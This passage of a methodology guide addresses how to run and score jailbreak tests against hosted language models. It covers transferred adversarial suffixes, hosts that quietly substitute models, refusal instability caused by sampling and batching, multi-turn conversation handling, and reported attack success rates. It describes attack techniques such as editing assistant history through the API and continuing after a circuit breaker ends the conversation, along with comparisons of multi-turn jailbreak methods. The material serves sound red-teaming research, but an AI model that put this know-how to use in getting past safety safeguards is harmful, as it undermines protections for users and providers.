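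A host can save money less conspicuously by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a test designed partly to detect this and reported good results, including against 4-bit copies of a model. Mei and colleagues later found that adapted versions of this test and Gao's had no power to detect 10% substitution using 200 API requests. Their comparison was harder because its alarm threshold was high enough to allow many legitimate differences between hosts, such as temperature, added system prompts and penalties for repeating words.

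Their own method runs each reply through a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising the tokens are. It adjusts the assumed temperature to fit the whole batch, since an honest host's settings tend to shift all the replies together, and then counts the replies that remain very surprising, which are more likely to come from a substitute. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the method almost never detected it. Endpoints with 4-bit weights also nearly always passed when replies were short, so a pass is poor evidence about numerical precision.

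These small fractions matter because transfer rates are often low. If a share *s* of requests goes to a substitute, the measured success rate is

measured rate = (1 − s) × a + s × b

where *a* is the success rate on the advertised model and *b* the rate on the substitute. Suppose a suffix never works on the advertised model but works 60% of the time on a substitute that handles a tenth of the requests. The tester would measure 6% and might report weak transfer. If they try each request ten times and count it as broken when any attempt succeeds, the rate rises to about 46%, assuming that the attempts are independent. None of these successes would come from the model in the report's title.

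Testers of private models have fewer options because they have no trusted copy of the weights. They can compare an endpoint with the official API or with its own earlier replies. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools that a model chooses to use, arguing that text is becoming a less reliable signal of identity for AI agents. A simpler precaution is to send a fixed set of harmless prompts before, during and after a suffix test. This may reveal a new model or temperature, but not a filter that reacts only to harmful requests. To help detect such a filter, the tester should also repeat some test requests without the suffix.

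### Counting refusals, blocks, cut-offs and failures separately

An attack usually fails because the model refused, but it can also fail because a filter blocked the exchange, the reply hit the token limit, or the request failed before producing any reply. Only a refusal is direct evidence about the model's own behaviour.

OpenAI's reply fields help to distinguish filtered, truncated and refused replies. A finish reason of "content_filter" means a filter removed content, and "length" means the output reached the limit. A finish reason of "stop" means the model finished normally, which can happen after a refusal or a full answer, so somebody still has to judge the text. Refusals also have a separate field, so a script that reads only the main text may miss them. Failed requests usually return an error code. For example, vLLM returns 404 for an unknown model name. Other providers may report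 a filter's decision as an error, so the tester has to save the error message as well as the code.

Suppose a tester sends 200 test requests with a suffix, once each, and gets these results.

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| The model complies | 24 |
| The model refuses | 96 |
| A filter blocks the exchange | 50 |
| The reply is cut off before anyone can judge it | 20 |
| The request fails | 10 |

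The same log supports several success rates.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All requests sent | 24 / 200 | 12.0% |
| Failed requests left out | 24 / 190 | 12.6% |
| Failures and cut-offs left out | 24 / 170 | 14.1% |
| Only compliance and refusals | 24 / 120 | 20.0% |
| Every trial without a refusal phrase counts as a success | 104 / 200 | 52.0% |

The last rule is an easy mistake to make, because an empty reply contains no refusal phrase. The third rule reasonably measures the whole service, filters included. The fourth measures the model alone only if the model would have treated the blocked requests like the others. An output filter may have blocked exactly those replies in which the model complied. If the model had complied in all 50 blocked trials, its compliance rate would be 74 out of 170, or 43.5%. If it had refused in all of them, the rate would be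 14.1%. We can't narrow this range from the log unless it shows at what point the filter acted.

The tester can rerun cut-off trials with a higher token limit and retry failed requests, as long as they set the rules in advance and apply them equally to the baseline trials. But retrying a blocked request gives the attack another chance, so those retries belong in a success rate that allows several attempts.

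### What to write down

*Jailbreaker* (Gupta, 2026) introduces a testing tool from the security firm SpecterOps and lists familiar failures of manual testing. People forget which prompt produced a reply, accidentally change the target's settings between runs, or never run a baseline. SpecterOps has a product to promote, but a good log can prevent these problems.

Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the endpoint's full web address, the claimed model version, the date of access and the pricing tier. They also recommend archiving every raw reply with its model name, response time, token counts and any token probabilities. For a suffix test, the tester should keep the exact request, including the system prompt, the suffix and all settings, because a suffix copied from a formatted document may have lost a space or gained a curly quotation mark. The tester should also record the source model,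 the search settings and the result of the round-trip test.

The log should include the model name from both the request and the reply, because they may differ. It should also include the requested and actual service tiers, OpenAI's term for the type of processing a customer pays for, because OpenAI warns that these can differ too. For scoring, the log should include the judge's version and instructions, the outcome category of every trial, and any retries. Saving the raw replies lets someone else apply another judge later without contacting the endpoint again.

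Such a record lets another person repeat the procedure but doesn't guarantee the same result. If the provider has withdrawn the model or changed a filter, the archived replies may be the only evidence of how the old system behaved.

### Permission, disclosure and suspended accounts

Suffix tests send large numbers of requests that look like misuse, and the provider can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker. OpenAI's API accepts an identifier for each end user, which helps it find people who may be breaking its usage policies. Before starting, the tester needs to check whether the provider's terms allow such testing and, if they are unclear, ask for written permission. Using a reseller doesn't avoid the problem, since Zhang and colleagues note that official terms prohibit reselling access keys and that OpenAI warns of account suspension for people who use or resell its API from unsupported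 countries.

A researcher access scheme may provide credits or a model that isn't yet public. A safe harbour is a provider's promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith under stated rules. A researcher can have one without the other. A research account may have different filters or limits from an ordinary one, which could change what the test measures, so the report should state the type of account.

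Disclosure can affect the measurements too. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the official model providers and to researchers who had used the resellers, but they didn't contact the resellers during the audit because a warning might have led them to change their endpoints. In a suffix test, the party that needs the warning is usually the provider, which may block the string soon afterwards. The tester should therefore finish the planned repetitions before reporting, unless the danger is urgent, and record the date of the report. Publishing the rates without the working string limits misuse, but other researchers must then ask for the string to check the result.

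When a provider suspends a tester's account, the missing trials may not be random. Suppose a tester plans 150 trials and loses access after 100, with 20 successes. The success rate is 20% for the completed trials, but it could be anywhere from 13% to 47% for all 150, depending on the other 50. If the test requests were sorted by topic, the missing trials may all concern the same few subjects. If the provider suspended the account because of the successful replies, then when the test ended depended on its results.

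Mixing baseline trials with the others in random order makes the trials completed before a suspension more representative and keeps the baseline from being lost entirely. After a suspension, the tester should contact the provider and report the gap. Continuing from a new account could break the provider's terms, and the new account might have different limits or filters.

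## Why the same request gets different answers

A tester who sends the same request and suffix to a hosted model ten times may get eight refusals and two answers, even if every message arrives intact. One reason is that the software normally samples each token at random, favoring more likely ones. Another is that the server's arithmetic can vary slightly each time. The provider may also have changed the model, or the hardware and software that run it, between requests.

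Sampling and arithmetic can make results vary from one attempt to the next even when the underlying success rate stays the same, while a change to the system can change that rate. Five refusals followed by five answers would be a reason to suspect a change, though this pattern occasionally occurs by chance.

### Temperature

For each possible next token, the model computes a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

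p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Raising the temperature narrows the gaps between the scaled logits and shifts probability from the leading token to the others, and lowering it does the opposite. The table shows this for an invented vocabulary of three tokens, any of which could begin a reply.

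| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| Sorry | 3 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Sure | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a special case and uses greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit.

Suppose the model complies whenever its reply begins with "Sure" and refuses otherwise. The attack then succeeds about once in 28 attempts at temperature 1, once in 8 at temperature 2, and never under greedy decoding (temperature 0), where the model always picks the most likely token. A success rate measured at a higher temperature therefore also includes less likely replies that real users will sometimes receive.

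People testing a suffix can't always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default, and Haiku 5.5 may do the same.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed makes the random draws repeatable but not the arithmetic. At temperature 1 in the example, a draw between 0 and 0.7054 selects "I" and a slightly higher one selects "Sorry". If the draw is 0.7053 and a rounding difference lowers the probability of "I" to 0.7052, the same seed produces a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also warns that numerical differences shift token probabilities and may therefore matter above temperature 0.

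### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the reply

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same request, partly because of how computers add numbers. It involves no random draw, so in theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, it should give the same output every time.

A computer stores these numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrates the effect with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Shuffling them repeatedly produced 102 different totals.

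Thinking Machines Lab argues that, contrary to a common assumption, unpredictable finishing times among a graphics chip's cores are rarely the reason the order varies when a language model runs. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was identical every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also found identical outputs on repeated runs, as long as the hardware, software versions, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same. The exceptions were a few programs that add results in the order they arrive. If a provider changes any of those four conditions, the replies may change too.

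On a busy server, the order of additions usually changes because the batch changes. Servers process several requests together in a batch to make full use of the chip, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how one request can share a batch with different requests on each run. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The number of requests being processed can thus affect the calculation for one request, although other users' words don't enter it. A system is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

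The differences are tiny and rarely matter. If the best token has a logit of 12.4 and the second best has 9.1, a shift of 0.01 doesn't change their order. If the logits are 12.405 and 12.400, the same shift can swap them, and greedy decoding then picks the other token.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how closely these swaps, or token flips, coincide with near-ties. They ran a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on text sequences one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all among the 4.3% where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Rerunning each sequence alone produced no changes, which rules out ordinary run-to-run variation.

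The number format made a large difference. In another run, the pair counted 320 flips with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 45 with float16, which keeps more digits, and none with 32-bit numbers. Input length had a less predictable effect. With 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, it had none in batches of 32 but disturbed the logits at over half of the positions in batches of 8 or 16. Checking repeatability at only one prompt length could therefore mislead a tester. Because a suffix lengthens the request, a request could in principle be perfectly repeatable without the suffix but not with it.

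A single flipped token can make two replies diverge, because the model computes every later token from the text so far. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared batched and reference runs of five open models at temperature 0, counting flips only up to the point where the texts first differed. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped, depending on the model and task. If every token had an independent 0.5% chance of flipping, a 200-token reply would have a 63% chance of containing at least one flip. Real flips cluster where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied, so some replies are much more stable than this estimate and others much less. In a conversation, a difference in one reply can also carry over into later turns.

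### A thousand replies to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The lab got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at the next one. From there, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other 8 said "New York City". Other differences appeared later. When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels (the small programs that carry out the arithmetic on the chip), all 1,000 replies were identical.

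The second result is more informative because it shows that batching caused the variation in this experiment. The figure of 80 depends heavily on the prompt and the length of the replies. If the company had stopped each reply after 100 tokens, it would have found only one version. The first difference between the replies is also harmless, since Queens is part of New York City.

### Why an API customer can't switch it off

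The fix has to run on the server. In vLLM, the operator turns it on with a start-up setting, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. The feature is in beta, requires certain chips and may slow the server down. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with vLLM's usual kernels and 42 seconds with the company's improved batch-invariant ones.

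A customer can't install batch-invariant kernels on a provider's server or choose which requests share a batch. Sending requests one at a time doesn't help, because the server may still batch them with other customers' requests. A tester who runs an open model on their own server can use batch-invariant kernels. With these and a fixed seed, the example in vLLM's manual should give repeatable replies even at temperature 0.7.

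The fix may slow models less than that speed test suggests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal loss of speed, which the developers value for debugging and consistent training. Chu and colleagues limit the extra computation by recalculating only the tokens where the top two logits are close. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, they had to recalculate 18.56% of tokens to make every reply repeatable. But one host of an open model may adopt these methods when another doesn't.

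The seed is the closest thing customers have had to a way of making replies repeatable. OpenAI says replies will mostly be identical if the seed, settings and system fingerprint match, with a small chance of differences. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, says some variation is "not uncommon" even then. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports on thousands of replies from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds. Differences were rare and began at a small number of token positions, as expected if they came from near-ties between candidate tokens.

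### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied how often changing the seed or temperature changes whether a model refuses a request. He sent 876 harmful requests from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, without adversarial suffixes, to four open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

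The table shows the flip rate, the share of requests for which the five replies at one temperature didn't all get the same label.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Mean | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Across all 20 replies, 24.9% of requests had at least one label that differed from the others. This rate tends to rise with the number of runs, because a single different label counts as a flip. The 24.9% is not the probability that a second attempt will get a different label from the first.

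At temperature 0 the software makes no random draws, so the seed can't explain the differences between replies. Larsen ran the models in vLLM with a batch size of 32 and without settings that enforce repeatable arithmetic. All five replies matched exactly for 73.4% of requests to Llama but only 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5. He thinks the likely cause is floating-point effects in batched processing. This fits the other evidence, but it would mean the batches varied between runs, which the study didn't test. He suggests repeating the experiment with settings that force each operation to be deterministic. That may not be enough, because a deterministic operation can still give different results for different batch sizes, so batch-invariant kernels would be a better control.

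The judge also caused some of the flips. It ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. This happened for 1 of the 643 Llama requests with five matching replies and 9 of the 154 such requests for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge were equally inconsistent on Qwen 2.5's other requests, it alone would cause flips on about 51 of the 876. The 7.8% average is better read as the instability of the model and judge together.

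### Three repeats and rare successes

To find out how reliable a single reply is, Larsen compared its label with the most common label among all 20 replies to the same request. The two agreed 92.5% of the time. This figure covers only Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge, and combines four temperatures. When Larsen compared five replies at a fixed temperature instead, agreement with the most common label was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. All these figures are slightly higher than they would be against fresh replies, because the most common label was always calculated with the reply being compared.

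The paper's conclusion recommends at least three replies per request, which raised agreement to 95.1% when the temperatures were mixed. Its abstract is more specific, recommending one reply at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten for a mixture.

Taking the most common label from several replies shows a tester what the model usually does, but it hides rare successes. Suppose a suffix works 5% of the time on each of a hundred requests, and the tester collects three replies to each request. The average success rate will be about 5% if every reply counts separately, 0.7% if the majority of three decides, and 14.3% if any success in three is enough. The number of repeats a tester needs depends on which of these rates they want and how small it might be.

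Larsen's results show that a model's less common replies matter. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of a request and a model, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully. For the median combination in this group, an attacker would need about two attempts on average to get a full answer. This estimate excludes combinations with no success in 20 replies, and a request that succeeds 1% of the time would be excluded about 82% of the time.

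A suffix may make outcomes less stable by moving a request from near-certain refusal towards the borderline. Larsen found that requests with higher compliance rates had less consistent labels. This is partly arithmetic, since each success makes the labels for a usually refused request less consistent. Stability also varied by subject in his exploratory analysis, where 89% of 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed), compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. The flip rate for a set of suffix tests could therefore be quite different from his.

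### Different words and different outcomes

Two replies can differ in every sentence and both be refusals. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5's five replies differed in wording for 82.4% of requests but in label for only 9.2%. The success rate is affected only when a reply changes between success and failure, so the number of different texts is a poor guide to the rate's uncertainty.

A change of label may not change whether an attack counts as a success. When Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, the flip rate across all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging it with refusal instead lowered the rate to 11.4%, so more than half of the original flips disappear if only full compliance counts as a success.

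Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested the effect of batching alone. He kept the temperature at 0 and compared replies to the same prompts under different batch conditions, at first on three models with one to three billion parameters. Under automatic scoring, labels changed on 0.51% of the safety tests. He then read 63 replies whose labels had changed and judged only 17 of the changes to be real. Most of the others came from scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as compliance. This correction lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%, although it relies on one person's reading.

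That is far below Larsen's 7.8%, but the two figures measure different things. Larsen counted any disagreement among five replies, used three labels and a judge that sometimes contradicted itself, and tested different models. When Kadadekar extended his test to 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and models whose wording changed more often also tended to have more label changes. In a separate check, he reran 55 cases that had looked unstable. The labels changed in 22 with vLLM's usual kernels and in none with batch-invariant ones.

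Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the 15-model comparison, 159 replies changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, though automatic scoring may have misclassified some of them. A suffix could succeed on 20 of 200 requests in each of two runs, but on a different 20 each time. The success rate would be 10% in both runs, and the difference would appear only in the log of individual trials.

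## Running and scoring conversations of several turns

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so a suffix test can go wrong in more ways. The model may receive a conversation that differs from the tester's log. Two testers can also get very different success rates from the same model because they count turns, retries or replies differently.

A turn here means one user message and the model's reply to it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark of attacks that take several turns, write the reply in turn t as

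r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

where M is the model, q_t is the user's message in that turn, and H_{t−1} is the history, meaning all the earlier messages and replies. The same message can therefore get a different reply because the history before it has changed.

### Who keeps the history

OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text request as independent, so either the tester's program or the provider has to supply the history every time. With client-held history, the program stores the messages and replies and resends them all with each new message. With server-held history, the provider stores the conversation under an identifier, and the program sends only that identifier and the new message.

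| Turn | Sent with client-held history | Sent with server-held history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message 1 | Message 1 |
| 2 | Message 1, reply 1, message 2 | Identifier, message 2 |
| 3 | Message 1, reply 1, message 2, reply 2, message 3 | Identifier, message 3 |

The model should receive the same five pieces of text in turn 3 whether the client or the server stores the conversation history. Storing it on the client gives the tester an exact record of what they sent and lets them edit the history. Storing it on the server leaves less room for errors in the tester's program, but the tester can't see the text the server assembled for the model.

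OpenAI's Chat Completions format leaves the client to manage the conversation history, according to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*. The newer Responses format lets either the client or the server keep it. To use history stored on the server, a request names either the previous response, which links the responses in a chain, or a conversation object, to which the server adds new items. By default, OpenAI deletes responses after 30 days but keeps those in a conversation object longer. Other providers may store conversations differently.

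### Lost turns, missing reasoning and extra branches

When the client stores the conversation history, turns go missing if the program saves the user's messages but not the model's replies. The model then receives several user messages in a row, and the server may return a normal answer rather than an error. Turns appear twice if the program adds a message to its list before sending it and adds it again when retrying a failed request. Sending the full list together with the previous response's identifier also duplicates the earlier turns.

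According to OpenAI's *Compact a response*, when a request refers to a previous response, the developer's instructions from that response don't carry over. A tester who sets a system prompt only in the first turn therefore runs the later turns without one.

With a reasoning model, the conversation history may include more than visible text. OpenAI's replies contain reasoning items, which the client can send back in encrypted form, and the company tells developers who manage the history themselves to preserve every item. A program that copies only the visible answer loses the reasoning items and may also lose a label that distinguishes intermediate updates from final answers. OpenAI recommends checking this label if GPT-5.5 treats an update as its final answer.

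When a request names the previous response, the API automatically makes the earlier reasoning items available, as OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains, but it doesn't necessarily include them all in the prompt. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives an example in which the visible text carries over from step to step but the reasoning doesn't. Some newer models have a setting that puts the available reasoning from all earlier turns back into the prompt. For the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to remove earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer. The correct way to handle earlier reasoning therefore depends on the model, and two companies hosting the same open model could handle it differently.

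Long conversations can also exceed the context window, the maximum number of tokens that one request can use, including the reply and any reasoning. RubyDoc.info's *Module*, a reference page for OpenAI's Ruby library, lists two ways of handling this. By default, the request fails with an error. With automatic truncation, the server drops items from the beginning of the conversation. A suffix in the first message would be among the first items dropped, and the tester may score the later turns as though it were still there.

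In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that automatic truncation cut any history above about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the limits of the models they had tried. This is one person's report, but testers can check for the same problem by tracking the input token count. OpenAI bills for all the earlier input tokens in a chain, so the count should rise with every turn. If it falls, part of the history is probably missing.

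A retry can create a second version of the conversation. Suppose the connection fails after the server has received message 3, and the program sends the message again. With client-held history, any reply to the first attempt is lost, and the conversation continues from the reply to the second. In a chain of responses, the server may hold two replies to message 3, and the conversation continues from whichever one the next request references. In a conversation object, the first attempt may already have added message 3 and a reply, so the retry duplicates the message. In that case, it is safest to restart the conversation and log the failed run.

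Deliberate branches are useful, for example to run the third turn 20 times after the same first two turns. The log should record each reply's identifier and the identifier of the reply before it, so that a reader can reconstruct every branch.

### Live and replayed history

A multi-turn test can use live history, where each new turn follows the replies the target model has just given, or replayed history, where the program sends the same fixed earlier turns, including the assistant's, on every run. The two methods can give very different success rates for the same model.

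Take a conversation of three turns in which the last message contains the test request. The first reply stays on course, meaning that the planned next message still makes sense after it, with a probability of 0.8. If it does, the second reply stays on course with a probability of 0.7. The last turn succeeds with a probability of 0.30 after two such replies and 0.02 otherwise. A live test would give

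0.8 × 0.7 × 0.30 + (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) × 0.02 = 0.168 + 0.009 = 0.177

or 17.7%. A replay of a history in which both replies stayed on course would give 30%.

The live rate measures how often this conversation succeeds from the start, while the replay rate measures how often the model complies once the conversation has reached a particular point. Both are useful, but reporting the 30% replay rate as the success rate of the whole conversation would overstate it by about 70%.

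Replay is better for finding where two models differ. Suppose a second model's first reply stays on course only half the time, and every other probability is the same. Its live rate is 11.8%, so it looks safer than the first model. Replay gives 30% for both, so they are equally vulnerable in the last turn and differ only earlier. Replay also needs fewer requests. A hundred live conversations take 300 requests and reach the favourable last turn about 56 times, while a hundred replays take 100 requests and reach it every time.

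A replay's result depends on which history the tester chose. A single history may be unusually favourable, so it's better to draw several at random from live runs. If the tester chose a history because it ended in a success, that success can't count towards the replay rate.

The assistant's replies in the history can also come from a different model or be written without one, so the target receives replies that it might never have written. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, point out that API users may be able to edit the assistant's earlier replies, which users of an ordinary chat interface can't do. Replaying an invented history therefore measures a risk from API customers. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, sent 40 fixed dialogues, selected on an open model, to five hosted models, with each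 dialogue in a single call, and measured success rates from 15% to 90%. Rates for live conversations could be quite different.

### Where the suffix goes and what counts as success

A report on a multi-turn suffix test has to state which turn carried the suffix. GCG fits a suffix to the text around it, and a suffix sent in the third turn follows two exchanges that weren't part of the search. Those exchanges might make the suffix weaker or stronger, and its first-turn success rate doesn't show which. To find out, the tester can send the same request and suffix as the opening message of one conversation and after two harmless exchanges in another, then repeat both tests without the suffix.

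The report also has to state whether the suffix stays in the conversation history. When the server stores the history, the suffix normally stays in it and can influence every later reply. When the client stores the history, the tester can delete the suffix from the first message before sending the second, while keeping the model's first reply. If the second-turn success rate stays the same after the deletion, the first reply is probably enough to explain it, but if the rate falls, the suffix was still having an effect.

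Zhang, Wei and colleagues let a judge score either a single reply or the whole conversation history. Scoring the whole history can detect an answer that the model spread over several replies, none of which would count as a success alone. A third rule counts the conversation as a success if any single reply is a success. Li and colleagues used this rule when they compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of human reviewers.

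Under the third rule, a longer conversation gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag 9.6% of harmless five-turn conversations. The baseline conversations should therefore have as many turns as those with the suffix. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o only to reject conversations that human reviewers had already accepted, which kept it from inflating their success rate.

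A run can stop at the first success, at the first refusal, after a fixed number of turns, or when the provider's software ends the conversation. This choice can change the measured success rate. One of the systems Li and colleagues tested, Gray Swan's Cygnet, has a "circuit breaker" that reacts to harmful content. It ended the conversation on Gray Swan's website, but a user could carry on through the API. The testers succeeded on 169 of 240 requests before the circuit breaker fired, which gives a rate of 70.4% for the website. They succeeded on another 17 only by continuing afterwards, which brings the rate for the API to 77.5%.

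Retries within a conversation can have an even larger effect. Suppose the tester in the earlier example discards any reply that goes off course and repeats that turn up to three times. If the attempts are independent, about 99% of conversations will reach the favourable last turn, and the live rate will rise from 17.7% to 29.7%. The increase comes from making more requests and keeping the convenient replies, not from any change in the model's vulnerability.

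### What human testers achieved in 2024

Li and colleagues, most of whom worked at Scale AI, hired experienced testers to try to break four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three testers worked on each request, independently and for at most 30 minutes each. Testers could send as many messages as they liked and choose among three temperatures. An attempt counted as a success only if the tester, another person and GPT-4o all agreed that it had succeeded.

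The team also ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG, on the three defences with public weights. RR alters the model's internal activations, LAT trains the model to withstand attacks on those activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer.

| Defence | Human testers | GCG | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
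| LAT | 75.4% | 2.9% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

These results were a serious problem for anyone who had relied on low success rates from automated attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that the extra turns explain why people succeeded more often. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, but no comparison group had the same half hour and was limited to single-turn attacks. The people could also adapt to each refusal, which GCG can't do. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison and suggest restricting testers to a single turn in future work.

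The GCG column doesn't measure transfer either, since the attack had full access to the weights of the models it attacked. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a suffix transferred from another model would compare with a human conversation on a hosted model.

### Conversations and repeated single requests

Researchers argued in 2025 that the gains from multi-turn attacks are largely the same as those from resampling, which means sending the same single-turn request repeatedly and counting any success. A three-turn conversation uses three requests, so comparing it with one single-turn request favors the conversation.

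A suffix that works 5% of the time has a 14.3% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. A three-turn conversation that also succeeds 14.3% of the time has nearly tripled the single-turn rate, but it does no better than three single-turn attempts. The live conversation in the earlier example, at 17.7%, would beat three attempts by about three percentage points. The replay rate of 30% would make that advantage look far larger because it leaves out failures before the last turn.

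The 14.3% is the most three attempts could achieve if each new attempt at a request is as likely to succeed as the first. Some requests are usually easier than others, which lowers the combined rate. If 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, three attempts still give 5%. If half succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, three attempts give 13.6%. The tester therefore has to run the repeated single requests, because calculating their combined success rate from the average can overstate how well resampling works.

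*AutoAdv* (2025) presents an automated attack and reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% in a single turn. It attributes the difference to the adaptive nature of the conversation and suggests that longer exchanges weaken the model's defences. But the two rates can't show that the conversation itself helped, because five independent attempts with a 35% success rate would succeed at least once 88.4% of the time, slightly more often than the conversations did. Resampling might not have matched the conversations in practice, since the true rate for five attempts could be anywhere between 35% and 88.4%.

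The benchmark *MultiBreak* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It compares conversations of two to six turns with single-turn adversarial prompts for the same harmful aims, allows one attempt at each, and finds that the conversations expose more failures. A six-turn conversation takes six requests, but if only the last reply can count as a success, the first five aren't extra chances in the way that five more single-turn requests would be. A report can count both requests, which is fair to someone who cares about cost, and final answers, which better tests whether the history makes the model more likely to comply.

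A three-turn conversation uses more input tokens than three separate requests because it resends the history with each new message. If every message has 100 tokens and every reply 400, the conversation uses 1,800 input tokens, while the separate requests use 300. Both produce 1,200 output tokens.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a fairer set-up than most. It allows one conversation of at most five turns and adjusts the single-turn methods to make roughly as many calls to the target. One of these methods, PAIR, uses a second language model to revise a prompt after each reply, for up to five rounds, but the target never receives the earlier attempts. This makes PAIR a useful control. Comparing it with plain repetition would help to show the effect of adapting to the replies, and comparing it with a conversation would help to show the effect of the history, though the methods' prompts also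 differ.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues measured how much the budget affects the success of multi-turn methods, though they didn't compare conversations with single requests. They ran five published methods on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each method's original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target. They then allowed at most 10 interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Finally, they kept the smaller budget and counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows the success rates on GPT-5.

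| Method | Up to 50 interactions, own judge | Up to 10 interactions, own judge | Up to 10 interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The order of the methods changed almost completely. Foot-In-The-Door fell from second place to last, mostly because of the judges, and Crescendo rose from last to second. The largest fall from the smaller budget alone was 35.9 percentage points, for ActorBreaker on Llama-3-70B. The first column alone is therefore a poor guide to which method works best under equal conditions. The methods also used their 50 interactions differently, so even with the same cap they didn't do the same amount of searching.

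These results support part of the resampling argument, since extra attempts clearly produced much of the success of some methods. But they don't show how well the same number of single-turn requests would have worked. Without that comparison, a high multi-turn success rate is good evidence that a model can fail in conversation, but not that the conversation caused the failure.

### After a suffix in the first turn

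Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, came closer to testing a suffix in a conversation with a hosted model. They drafted the work in June 2024 and used models from that period. They sent each of 320 HarmBench requests with an attack, then asked follow-up questions without a new one. The first message, including any suffix, stayed in the conversation history.

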